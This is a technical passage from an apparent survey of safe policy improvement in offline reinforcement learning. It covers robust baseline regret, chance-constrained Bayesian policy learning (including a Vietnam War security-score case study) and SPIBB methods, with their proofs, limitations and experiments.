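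Lobo and colleagues compared the methods by the 5th percentile of each policy's expected return over posterior models not used for training. The two population problems have 50 states and differ in the number of posterior draws.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at every step | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible regions, optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
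| Credible regions, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-Robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |

The credible regions in the table use the sum of absolute deviations. On the five-state RiverSwim problem, the confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so neither is clearly better. Optimised weights account for nearly all of the gain on the inventory problem, where Soft-Robust, a competing method, did slightly better than either. Taking percentiles at every step helps mainly on the population problems, as expected from the comparison of sizes. The evaluation models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the results show how well each method optimises the criterion but don't test whether the posterior gives the true environment its proper weight.

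## Comparing the new policy and the baseline in the same uncertain model

A percentile method gives the clinic a performance level that its new policy will probably reach, but it doesn't show whether the baseline would have done better. The clinic could compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, but this test rejects many real improvements because it evaluates the two policies in different models.

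Suppose patients under the baseline can work in a share $p$ of all months. The clinic knows only roughly how the illness develops, so $p$ may be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The new policy adds a measure with a well-known effect, which raises the share to $p + 0.1$. The test rejects the new policy because its worst case, 0.4, is below the baseline's best case, 0.7. But the worst case occurs when $p$ is 0.3 and the best case when $p$ is 0.7, and these can't both be true. In any one model, the new policy is better by 0.1. To pass, it would have to add at least 0.4, the full width of the range. The baseline would also fail if it were tested as its own replacement, because its worst case, 0.3, is below its best case, 0.7.

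A high worst case doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Suppose a third policy earns 0.5 whatever $p$ is.

| Policy | If $p=0.3$ | If $p=0.7$ | Worst case | Smallest gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New policy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Constant policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Robust optimisation picks the constant policy because it has the highest worst case, and the clinic loses 0.2 if $p$ is in fact 0.7.

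### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues evaluate both policies in the same model and look for the policy whose smallest gain is largest:

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal P} \big(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of a reference policy, so this criterion minimises the largest regret relative to the baseline. Petrik and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that measured regret relative to the optimal policy. That regret doesn't show whether a policy beats the baseline.

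The solution needs no separate safety test. The baseline is one of the candidates and its gain over itself is zero, so the maximum can't be negative. If $\mathcal P$ contains the true model, the returned policy is at least as good as the baseline there, and the maximum itself is a guaranteed gain. The criterion is also never stricter than the test with separate bounds, because for every policy

$$\min_{M}\big(\rho(\pi, M) - \rho(\pi_b, M)\big) \;\ge\; \min_{M}\rho(\pi, M) - \max_{M}\rho(\pi_b, M)$$

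Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-state problem. In the first state, the outcomes are certain, and the baseline earns 0 while the optimal policy earns 1. In the second, both policies take the same action, which adds either 10 or −10 to the return. The optimal policy's worst return is therefore −9 and the baseline's best is 10, so comparing these separate bounds would lead us to reject the optimal policy, even though it is better by exactly 1 in either case. If the uncertain amount were 1,000 instead of 10, the bounds would be further apart, but the improvement would still be 1.

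HCPI and the test with separate bounds accept or reject a policy as a whole. A policy chosen using robust baseline regret can instead keep the baseline in some states and depart from it in others. Suppose half the clinic's patients are mild and half severe, and each patient receives one treatment. For mild patients, the new drug raises the chance of being able to work by between 0.04 and 0.08. For severe patients, the data are poor, and the effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3. Giving the new drug to everyone has a worst-case effect of $0.5 \times 0.04 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = -0.08$. Giving it only to mild patients guarantees a gain of at least $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$, because severe patients then get the same treatment under both policies and the uncertainty about them cancels.

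With repeated visits, the cancellation is less complete. If the new policy changes how many mild patients become severe, it also changes how much the clinic's performance depends on the severe state. Uncertainty about that state then affects the two policies differently, even if they prescribe the same drug there. The best states in which to keep the baseline's action therefore depend on the whole policy.

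Petrik and colleagues also bound the solution's loss relative to the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\bar e_{\pi^*} + \bar e_{\pi_b}\big)$$

where $\bar e_{\pi}$ is the average of the error limits for the state-action pairs that $\pi$ uses, weighted by how often it uses them. The loss is also never greater than the baseline's own. With the clinic's earlier numbers, the factor in front is again 760, so the bound is still loose. But the bound for plain optimisation in the estimated model contains the largest error of any pair. Here, a drug that neither the optimal policy nor the baseline prescribes can have the maximum error of 2 without affecting the bound.

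### Why the solution may be random and hard to find

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but minimizing robust baseline regret may require a randomized one. Another example from Petrik and colleagues shows this with two possible models and two ways to change the baseline.

| Change | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
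| A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither change alone guarantees a gain, because the true model may be the one in which that change has no effect. Choosing between them at random guarantees an average gain of half a unit. The best guaranteed gain from a deterministic policy here is zero, so no constant factor bounds the loss from considering only deterministic policies. At a clinic, a random policy would mean choosing between two treatments for a patient by chance.

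Finding the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline is NP-hard, even with the rectangular uncertainty sets that make ordinary robust optimisation tractable. The worst model for this comparison must lower the new policy's return while raising the baseline's. If both policies use the same state-action pair, its transition probabilities affect both returns, and the worst choice of probabilities depends on the rest of the model.

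Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. They start from Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes it true, and encode each assignment as a choice of transition probabilities. The two policies' returns can reach −1 and 1 at the same time only if the assignment makes the formula true, so a fast method for finding the worst model would solve satisfiability quickly.

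### Two approximations

The problem becomes easy if the clinic knows the baseline's transition probabilities exactly. The baseline then has the same performance in every model of the set, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of policies. What remains is an ordinary robust MDP, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues base their approximate algorithm on this case:

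1. It takes the estimated model and a limit on the error for each state-action pair.
2. It sets the error to zero for every pair in which the action is the baseline's.
3. It returns the policy with the highest worst case over the resulting smaller set.

They give two reasons for ignoring the baseline's errors. First, the baseline has often generated the data, so its transitions may be well estimated. Second, an error in a transition that both policies use often changes both returns by similar amounts. In the example with the uncertain 10 or −10, the algorithm does find the optimal policy.

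However, the algorithm's output is guaranteed to be safe only if the assumption holds, and it may not hold in states that the baseline rarely visits, because there are few data from them. Suppose five patients with a rare complication go to a special ward, where the baseline prescribes the standard drug, and four recover. The algorithm treats this 80% recovery rate as exact. If 60% of all other patients currently recover, and the clinic knows that it can admit anyone to the ward, the algorithm will recommend sending everyone there. If the true recovery rate on the ward is 40%, fewer of the other patients will recover than before.

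The reward-adjusted MDP is a simpler method from the same paper. It keeps the estimated transition probabilities and lowers each reward according to the possible error $e(x,a)$:

$$\tilde R(x,a) = R(x,a) - \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,e(x,a)$$

Any standard planning algorithm can then find the best policy. The value of the next state is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so the penalty covers the largest loss the error could cause at that step. A policy's performance in the adjusted model is therefore a lower bound on its true performance. It is also no higher than the worst case over the corresponding ambiguity set, so this method is more cautious than a robust MDP. At the clinic, an error of 0.1 would lead to a penalty of 1.9 per visit, although the reward for a good month is only 1. The method returns the new policy only if that policy's adjusted performance exceeds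 the baseline's best case, so it also has the problem of separate bounds.

### Experiments and objections

Petrik and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated website with 36 states, covering 12 stages of a customer's visit at three levels of satisfaction each. The baseline was the best policy that ignores satisfaction. Over 40 runs, the approximate regret algorithm reliably returned safe policies, and when data were scarce it improved on the baseline much more than the other methods. The best policy in the estimated model was sometimes far worse than the baseline, and the reward-adjusted method was extremely conservative. The data came from a policy that chose actions at random, so the good results did not depend on extra data about the baseline's actions.

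The other test was trading electricity with a battery. The physics of the battery is well understood, so the only uncertainty was how the price moved between ten levels. The baseline came from a simplified model with three price levels. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, but there were only five runs. The problem also suits a paired comparison unusually well, because the battery owner's actions don't affect the price.

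Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their comparisons mainly because it assumes that the baseline's transitions contain no error. If the baseline gives every action some probability, as it did in all their experiments, this assumption treats every transition as error-free, so the method amounts to trusting the estimated model. The objection matters for a clinic whose doctors sometimes disagree, but less for a website with a deterministic rule, the case Petrik and colleagues define. Laroche and colleagues add that the algorithm takes so much computation that its safety is hard to measure except on simple tasks.

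They also argue that the algorithm needs a conservative safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test consistently failed in their experiments. The published algorithm has no such test, so it relies entirely on the assumption about the baseline. The exact regret criterion needs neither the test nor the assumption, so the failures are evidence against its approximations, not against the criterion itself.

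Laroche and colleagues ran the robust MDP and the reward-adjusted MDP, and the safety test failed every time for both. On a 25-square grid, the robust MDP with its test returned the baseline whenever it had fewer than 50,000 trajectories. Without the test, it produced policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. Like the constant policy in the first table, these policies have a predictable return that is lower than the baseline's.

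In theory, the reward-adjusted MDP required a penalty of about $100/\sqrt{N}$ for a state-action pair with $N$ observations. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so the penalty would still be as large as that reward after 10,000 observations. Laroche and colleagues got the best results with $0.003/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 33,000 times smaller and has no guarantee. With 0.004, the policies avoided the goal, and with 0.002, the penalty had hardly any effect. At 0.003, average performance was very good, but with small datasets the worst 1% of runs fell below the baseline. The method was unsafe more often on randomly generated environments, especially when the baseline was already good.

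### Limiting the posterior probability of harm

A Bayesian version of the paired comparison replaces the worst case with a probability. Laroche and colleagues formulate it as maximising average performance over the posterior, provided that the new policy falls short of the baseline by more than $\zeta$ with posterior probability at most $\delta$. Such a limit on the probability that a condition fails is called a chance constraint. It can be checked by evaluating both policies in each posterior draw and finding the fraction of draws in which the new policy is worse by more than $\zeta$. In the five draws from the previous section, the new drug's value minus the standard drug's is 0.98, −0.72, 1.40, −1.14 and 0.72. The new drug is better by 0.25 on average but worse in two of the five draws, so with $\zeta = 0$ it fails the constraint at any $\delta$ below 0.4. The policy that earns $p+0.1$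 would pass at every $\delta$.

Checking one policy is easy, but searching over policies is as difficult as it is for the percentile criterion. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, avoid this difficulty by considering single decisions and defining the risk differently. They divide the population into groups whose members have the same recorded characteristics. The average conditional risk is the probability that a randomly drawn group does worse on average under the new policy than under the baseline. Their example has two groups of equal size:

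| | Baseline | Policy I | Policy II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in group A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Result in group B | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Average result | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average conditional risk | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A guarantee on average performance can't distinguish policy I from policy II, however much data there is. The risk depends on which characteristics define the groups, since a finer division may reveal harm that a coarser one hides. The risk doesn't measure the share of individuals who are worse off. To calculate that share, we would need to know how each person would have fared under both decisions, and the data includes only one of the two outcomes for each person.

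The true effects are uncertain, so Jia and colleagues average the risk over the posterior and keep the result below a limit $\varepsilon$. Let $f(x)$ be the share of the population in group $x$. For each possible decision $a$, let $b(x,a)$ be the posterior mean gain over the baseline's decision and $r(x,a)$ the posterior probability that $a$ is worse. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \sum_x f(x)\,b(x,\pi(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x f(x)\,r(x,\pi(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

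One can estimate every $b$ and $r$ from posterior draws before the search. Both sums are linear in the variables that assign decisions to groups, so the problem becomes a linear programme with one added constraint, or an integer linear programme if each group must get a single decision. Each departure from the baseline uses up some of the permitted risk and adds some expected gain.

For example, suppose the baseline treats nobody and there are two groups of equal size. The posterior for the treatment effect has mean 10 and variance 100 in the first group, and mean 1 and variance 0.1 in the second. The probability of harm is about 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second, so treating everyone has an average risk of about 8%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, everyone receives treatment, and the expected gain per person is 5.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only the second group receives treatment,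 and the expected gain falls to 0.5.

The calculation is simple because the average risk does not depend on whether different groups suffer harm in the same models. A decision that is certain to harm 5% of groups has a risk of 5%, and so does a decision that harms every group in 5% of the models. The measure also counts a small loss the same as a large one. Limiting the average risk to 5% is therefore different from ensuring that overall performance stays above the baseline's with 95% probability.

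In simulations with 50 to 500 people, Jia and colleagues found that a stricter limit reduced the true risk. A limit of around 0.05 also gave better average results than no limit, especially with small or noisy samples, because it prevented changes based on chance patterns in the data. When a deterministic baseline had generated the data, priors that assumed smoother effects extrapolated further from the observed decisions, which increased the true risk and generally lowered average performance.

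### Security scores in the Vietnam War

Jia and colleagues applied their method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used to rate the security of regions in South Vietnam. The 1969 version summarised 169 military, political and socioeconomic indicators in 20 scores, then combined these through three levels of fixed tables into one score from 1 to 5. Air force commanders consulted this final score when choosing targets, and regions with a score of 1 had the highest priority. Dell and Querubin (2018) had compared regions just above and just below the cutoffs between scores and found that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, because they increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement.

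In the new study, researchers asked whether data available at the time could have produced better tables. They used the scores from the last quarter of 1969 and measures of safety, the economy and civic society from January 1970. Commanders had targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions. The policy in this analysis is the rule that assigns the score, and the commanders still decide on the strikes. Importance weights would be useless because regions with the same inputs always received the same score. The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, a flexible Bayesian model, to extrapolate to scores that a region had not received. They kept the structure of the system and required that a better input never lower the score.

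They first changed only the last table, which combines a military, a political and a socioeconomic score. As they relaxed the limit on risk, the method changed more of the table's 125 entries and the expected outcomes improved. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new table generally rated regions as more secure, which would probably have led to fewer air strikes. It gave less weight to the military score and more to the socioeconomic one.

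When they allowed all the tables to change, socioeconomic factors again became more important for all three outcomes. For the economy and civic society, the activity and presence of enemy forces mattered much less, and law enforcement and local self-defence forces mattered somewhat more. Varying the smoothness of the prior led to broadly the same conclusions.

The direction of these changes fits the finding that the air strikes did harm but does not independently confirm it, because both studies use the same outcome measures. The estimated improvements come from the model that selected the new tables, and there are no outcomes under the new scores to check them against. The model also assumes that a region's score affects only that region, which is doubtful in a war because an air strike on one region can drive fighters and refugees into the next.

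## Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Because robust baseline regret is hard to minimise exactly, Laroche and colleagues proposed a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which considers only policies that match the baseline where data are scarce. If the clinic has treated enough patients in a given state with a given drug, SPIBB may change how often patients in that state get it. Otherwise, doctors prescribe the drug to those patients as often as before.

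### The algorithm

SPIBB needs the data, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold $N_\wedge$. It works as follows:

1. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and marks every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations as uncertain.
2. It builds the estimated model $\hat M$ and starts from an allowed policy, such as the baseline.
3. It computes the value $Q(x,a)$ of every action in every state, which is the expected return in $\hat M$ from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following the current policy afterwards.
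4. In each state, it gives every uncertain action its baseline probability, and it gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest value.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Without the restriction in step 4, this procedure is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP. The restriction adds almost no computing time.

The table shows one improvement step for a state with four drugs and $N_\wedge = 10$. The values and probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, and the patient numbers are invented.

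| Drug | Patients | Estimated value | Baseline probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Drugs A and D have too few patients, so they keep their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining 0.7 goes to drug C, which has a higher estimated value than B. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0. Ordinary optimisation would give everyone drug D, whose estimated value of 4.0 is based on eight patients.

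SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed, because a single well-observed action keeps its baseline probability. If a website has always followed a deterministic rule, its data contain only one action per state, and SPIBB returns that rule however long the record is.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, distinguish methods that restrict the set of policies, like SPIBB, from methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, like the reward-adjusted MDP. R-MIN, a method of the second kind, also uses a count threshold, but gives every uncertain state-action pair the worst possible value. The low values spread to the states and actions that lead to such pairs. At the clinic, R-MIN would steer patients away from a state in which every treatment is rare in the data, even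 if the doctors handle that state well. SPIBB would follow the doctors' usual practice in that state.

### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB converges to the best policy in the estimated model among all those that copy the baseline on uncertain pairs. They also prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this policy $\pi$ satisfies $\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta$, where

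$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[\rho(\pi,\hat M) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value. The formula follows *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) and the appendix of the original paper, whose main text instead prints the logarithm outside the square root.

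The first term bounds the loss caused by errors in the model, and it halves when $N_\wedge$ quadruples. The bracket is the gain over the baseline in the estimated model, which can't be negative because the baseline is one of the allowed policies. If the gain exceeds the first term, $\zeta$ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Since $\zeta$ depends on the new policy, the clinic can compute its exact value only after running the algorithm.

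Petrik and colleagues' bound for plain optimisation uses the largest error of any state-action pair. In all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, that error would have been 2, the maximum, which makes the bound useless. In the SPIBB theorem, the user chooses $N_\wedge$, and pairs with fewer than $N_\wedge$ observations do not affect the first term of the bound. But the theorem gives a useful $\zeta$ only when $N_\wedge$ is very large, so users usually treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune, as Wienhöft and colleagues note.

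### Why the theorem holds

The proof starts with the well-observed pairs. For one pair with $N$ observations, the chance that the error in the transition probabilities exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $2^S e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$, where $2^S$ is the number of subsets of next states in which the estimates could be off. Adding these chances over all $SA$ pairs, with a factor of 2 that leaves room for errors in the rewards, and setting the total to $\delta$ gives

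$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no well-observed pair has a larger error than this.

The uncertain pairs could still have errors of any size, and the new policy continues to use them. The proof treats them as part of the environment. Every allowed policy gives a rare drug exactly the baseline's probability, so the learner can no more control its use than the course of the illness. Laroche and colleagues combine each well-observed action with whatever rare actions follow it, up to the next visit at which the policy has a free choice. For example, "drug C, then any rare drugs the doctors prescribe" becomes one compound action.

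The clinic can estimate the result of this compound action without knowing what any rare drug does, because its records show what happened to the patients who received drug C, including those who later received rare drugs. This works only if the doctors chose the rare drugs with the baseline's probabilities, so the theorem requires that the baseline generated the data. In the new problem, every action has enough observations and policies are no longer restricted, so the ordinary convergence proof for policy iteration applies.

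Finally, the proof converts errors in transitions into errors in return. For any allowed policy, performance in the estimated model differs from true performance by at most $2\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. (Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this bound would be enough but have not proved it.) The estimate may be too high for the new policy and too low for the baseline, so the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus $4\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the theorem's bound.

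For a fixed $V_{\max}$, SPIBB's error term grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter, while the variance of importance weights grows exponentially. But unlike importance sampling, SPIBB needs a finite set of states that satisfy the Markov assumption.

Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on a gridworld with data from a random policy, which violates the theorem's condition. SPIBB still did better than the competing methods, but it was not completely safe with 20 or fewer trajectories and an $N_\wedge$ of 10 or less.

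### Looser rules for uncertain actions

The strict rule can seem too cautious, since it keeps prescribing drug A, which looks worst, and can't prescribe more of drug D, which looks best. Two variants relax the rule, and the table applies them to the same state.

| | Baseline | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Soft SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug B | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
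| Drug C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Drug D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Average estimated value | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Valid safety theorem | – | yes | no | no |

The relaxed version, also by Laroche and colleagues, may lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest, giving each uncertain action its baseline probability, until it reaches a well-observed action, which gets all the remaining probability. Drug D therefore keeps its 0.2, drug C gets 0.8, and drug A gets nothing.

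The safety proof doesn't cover the relaxed version, because the use of rare drugs now varies between policies and can't be treated as part of the environment. Suppose the four patients on drug A were unlucky and the drug's true value is 9. The baseline's true average is then 3.4. The strict version raises this average to 3.8, but the relaxed version lowers it to 3.2 by dropping drug A, the best drug.

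In most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, however, the relaxed version was safer and better than the strict one. A reasonable baseline tends to choose actions that are better than average, so an action it rarely takes and that looks bad in the data probably is bad. When a random policy generated the data, this advantage disappeared and the strict version did slightly better. The relaxed version may also be a poor choice for a clinic that plans to update its policy repeatedly, because once the policy drops a drug, the clinic collects no more data on it.

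Soft SPIBB replaces the threshold with a budget. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, allow any change of policy for which, in every state,

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a|x) - \pi_b(a|x)\big| \le \epsilon$$

The user sets the budget $\epsilon$. The error $e(x,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_D(x,a)}$, so a given change in an action's probability uses more of the budget when the action is rare in the data. Strict SPIBB is the special case in which $e(x,a)$ is infinite for uncertain actions and small enough for the others that changing them never exhausts the budget.

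Nadjahi and colleagues solve the problem in each state either exactly, by linear programming, or approximately, with a much faster method. The fast method moves probability from the action with the lowest value to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error. It then repeats this with the next-worst action until it has used up the budget.

For the table, the budget is 0.2 and the error is $1/\sqrt{N_D}$, which is 0.5 for drug A, 0.25 for B and 0.35 for D. Moving drug A's whole share of 0.1 to drug D uses $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.35) \approx 0.085$ of the budget. The rest is enough to move another 0.19 from drug B to drug D. Drug D now goes to 49% of patients instead of 20%. This increase is risky because it relies on eight observations, and the other two versions rule it out.

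### The gap in the soft version's proof

Nadjahi and colleagues described soft SPIBB as provably safe, and later papers repeated the claim. The proof for the full algorithm assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly. Under the baseline, the average error $e$ at the next state-action pair must be at most $\kappa$ times the error at the current one, for some constant $\kappa$ below $1/\gamma$. With the clinic's $\gamma = 0.95$, the error can grow by at most about 5% per step on average.

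Scholl and colleagues show that for every discount factor between 0 and 1, there is an environment that violates this assumption, whatever the data. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment, after which each enters one of two new states that no other patients reach. Each new state then has 50 patients on average. Errors are proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so they grow by about 41%, a factor of $\sqrt 2$. This is enough to violate the assumption for any discount factor above about 0.71. With $n$ equally likely new states, errors grow by a factor of at least $\sqrt n$.

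Such branching is common. In the randomly generated test environments used by Nadjahi and colleagues, Scholl and colleagues found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6. The exact and approximate algorithms rely on the same theorem, so both lose their guarantee. Nobody has proved soft SPIBB safe, though this does not show that it produces bad policies.

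Nadjahi and colleagues gave a second theorem that does not need the assumption. It requires that, in every state, the new policy chooses actions whose average value under the baseline is at least as high as the baseline's own. Soft SPIBB satisfies this condition if it stops after one improvement step. But Scholl and colleagues found a problem with this theorem too, because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to values computed from the estimated model, which are not averages of independent observations.

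They repaired the theorem by using the average of the returns observed after each state-action pair, assuming these returns are independent. Their algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, enforces the condition on action values as well as the budget. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its policy falls short of the baseline by no more than $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in any state, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return in absolute value.

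The repaired guarantee provides little assurance at the settings that performed best in their tests, $\delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$ or 2. With $\delta = 1$, it holds with probability at least zero. With $\epsilon = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.95, it allows a loss of $20\,G_{\max}$, although two policies can differ in performance by at most $2\,G_{\max}$.

Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB performed best of all the SPIBB methods, but it has no guarantee. It counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget, following the same reasoning as the relaxed version. In the four-drug example, it would give drug D to about 77% of patients.

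### When the baseline is unknown

All these methods copy the baseline's action probabilities, which a clinic whose doctors decide case by case does not have. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with the observed frequencies:

$$\hat\pi_b(a|x) = \frac{N_D(x,a)}{N_D(x)}$$

where $N_D(x)$ is the number of decisions recorded in state $x$. In states with no data, every action gets the same probability. If the original method has tolerance $\zeta$ and failure probability $\delta$, the version with estimated probabilities has

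$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3SA + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}, \qquad \hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta'$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and the user chooses $\delta'$. For the clinic with two states, three actions, 1,000 patients and $\delta' = 0.01$, the extra tolerance is 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 20. With 100,000 patients it is 0.54.

Raising $N_\wedge$ doesn't reduce this extra term. Simão and colleagues point out that if it did, someone could start with an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had generated it, and get a guaranteed improvement over that policy. The term depends on the number of patients, not visits, because one patient's visits are not independent and together count as a single trajectory.

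The weakest step of the proof applies the original guarantee as if $\hat\pi_b$ had generated the data. Simão and colleagues justify this by noting that $\hat\pi_b$ makes the data more likely than the true baseline does. However, the guarantee is for a policy fixed before the data are collected, and $\hat\pi_b$ is calculated from them.

In tests with finite sets of states, methods using the estimated baseline did slightly better on average than those using the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that random errors in the estimate sometimes make a good action more likely, and that the algorithm can often avoid states where they make a bad one more likely. With very small datasets, however, the estimated baseline was less reliable than the true one, and the worst results of the methods using it were about as poor as its own.

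### Neural networks and approximate counts

Counting works only if the same states recur. A patient described by twenty laboratory measurements, or a helicopter described by its exact position and speed, is practically never in the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore combined SPIBB with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the state. For a recorded transition with reward $r$ and next state $x'$, their SPIBB-DQN trains the network to predict

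$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\sum_{a' \in U} \pi_b(a'|x')\,Q(x',a') + \Big(\sum_{a' \notin U} \pi_b(a'|x')\Big)\max_{a' \notin U} Q(x',a')\Big]$$

where $U$ is the set of uncertain actions in $x'$. If $x'$ is the state with the four drugs, the bracket is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.7 \times 3 = 3.0$. An ordinary DQN would use the highest value, 4. With a finite set of states and exact values, repeated updates towards this target lead to the same policy as SPIBB.

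To decide which actions are uncertain, the method uses a pseudo-count, which adds up how similar the recorded states are to the present one:

$$\tilde N(x,a) = \sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\max\big(0,\ 1 - d(x,x_i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary distance between two states. An identical state counts as 1, a state at distance 0.5 counts as 0.5, and a state at distance 1 or more counts as 0.

The test used a simulated helicopter with random disturbances to its position and speed. The learner chose among nine combinations of thrust. A flight ended when the helicopter went too fast or left the area. The reward was −1 for going too fast and between −1 and 10 for leaving the area, depending on how close the helicopter was to a target corner. The baseline was a partly trained DQN with some randomness in its choices. Laroche and colleagues trained on 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, with 300 runs per setting.

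An ordinary DQN, trained on the same data, did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's average when $N_\wedge$ was 1 or more, and on the average of the baseline's worst 10% when $N_\wedge$ was 8 or more. The ordinary DQN did badly partly because it was unstable. When trained repeatedly on one dataset, it produced very different policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN gave stable results when $N_\wedge$ was 4 or more.

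Simão and colleagues repeated the task with 1,000 datasets per method and two estimates of the baseline, one from pseudo-counts and one from a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average performance.

| Method | Baseline copied | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | true | 92.8% | 99.2% |
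| SPIBB | neural estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft SPIBB | true | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft SPIBB | neural estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft SPIBB | pseudo-count estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |
| Reward-adjusted MDP | none | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary DQN | none | 0.1% | 7.6% |

Both estimated baselines performed worse than the true one, so the methods that copied them started at a disadvantage. With 10,000 transitions, these methods still nearly always did at least as well as the true baseline. With 3,000, SPIBB with an estimated baseline fell short of the true baseline in more than 40% of runs, although its average return was almost the same. Laroche and colleagues earlier reported no success with the reward-adjusted method on this task, but the largest penalty coefficient they tried was 0.1, whereas Simão and colleagues used 1 and 1.75.

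The method loses its guarantee when the counts are approximate, because the concentration inequality in the proof applies to repeated observations of the same state-action pair. Ten records at a distance of 0.5 give a pseudo-count of 5, although none of them is from the state itself. They are informative only if nearby states behave similarly. This is plausible for a helicopter in open air, but two patients with nearly the same measurements can react very differently to a drug because one is allergic to it. The pseudo-count also depends on the units of the measurements, and the neural network adds further errors.

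Laroche and colleagues chose the helicopter task partly because distance between states is meaningful there. Simão and colleagues consider the lack of reliable ways to measure a model's uncertainty the main limitation of SPIBB methods. Researchers have developed other pseudo-counts for exploration, where mistaking a few unfamiliar actions for familiar ones does little harm. In SPIBB, one such mistake can ruin the policy if the action's value is overestimated.

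### A guarantee for learning online

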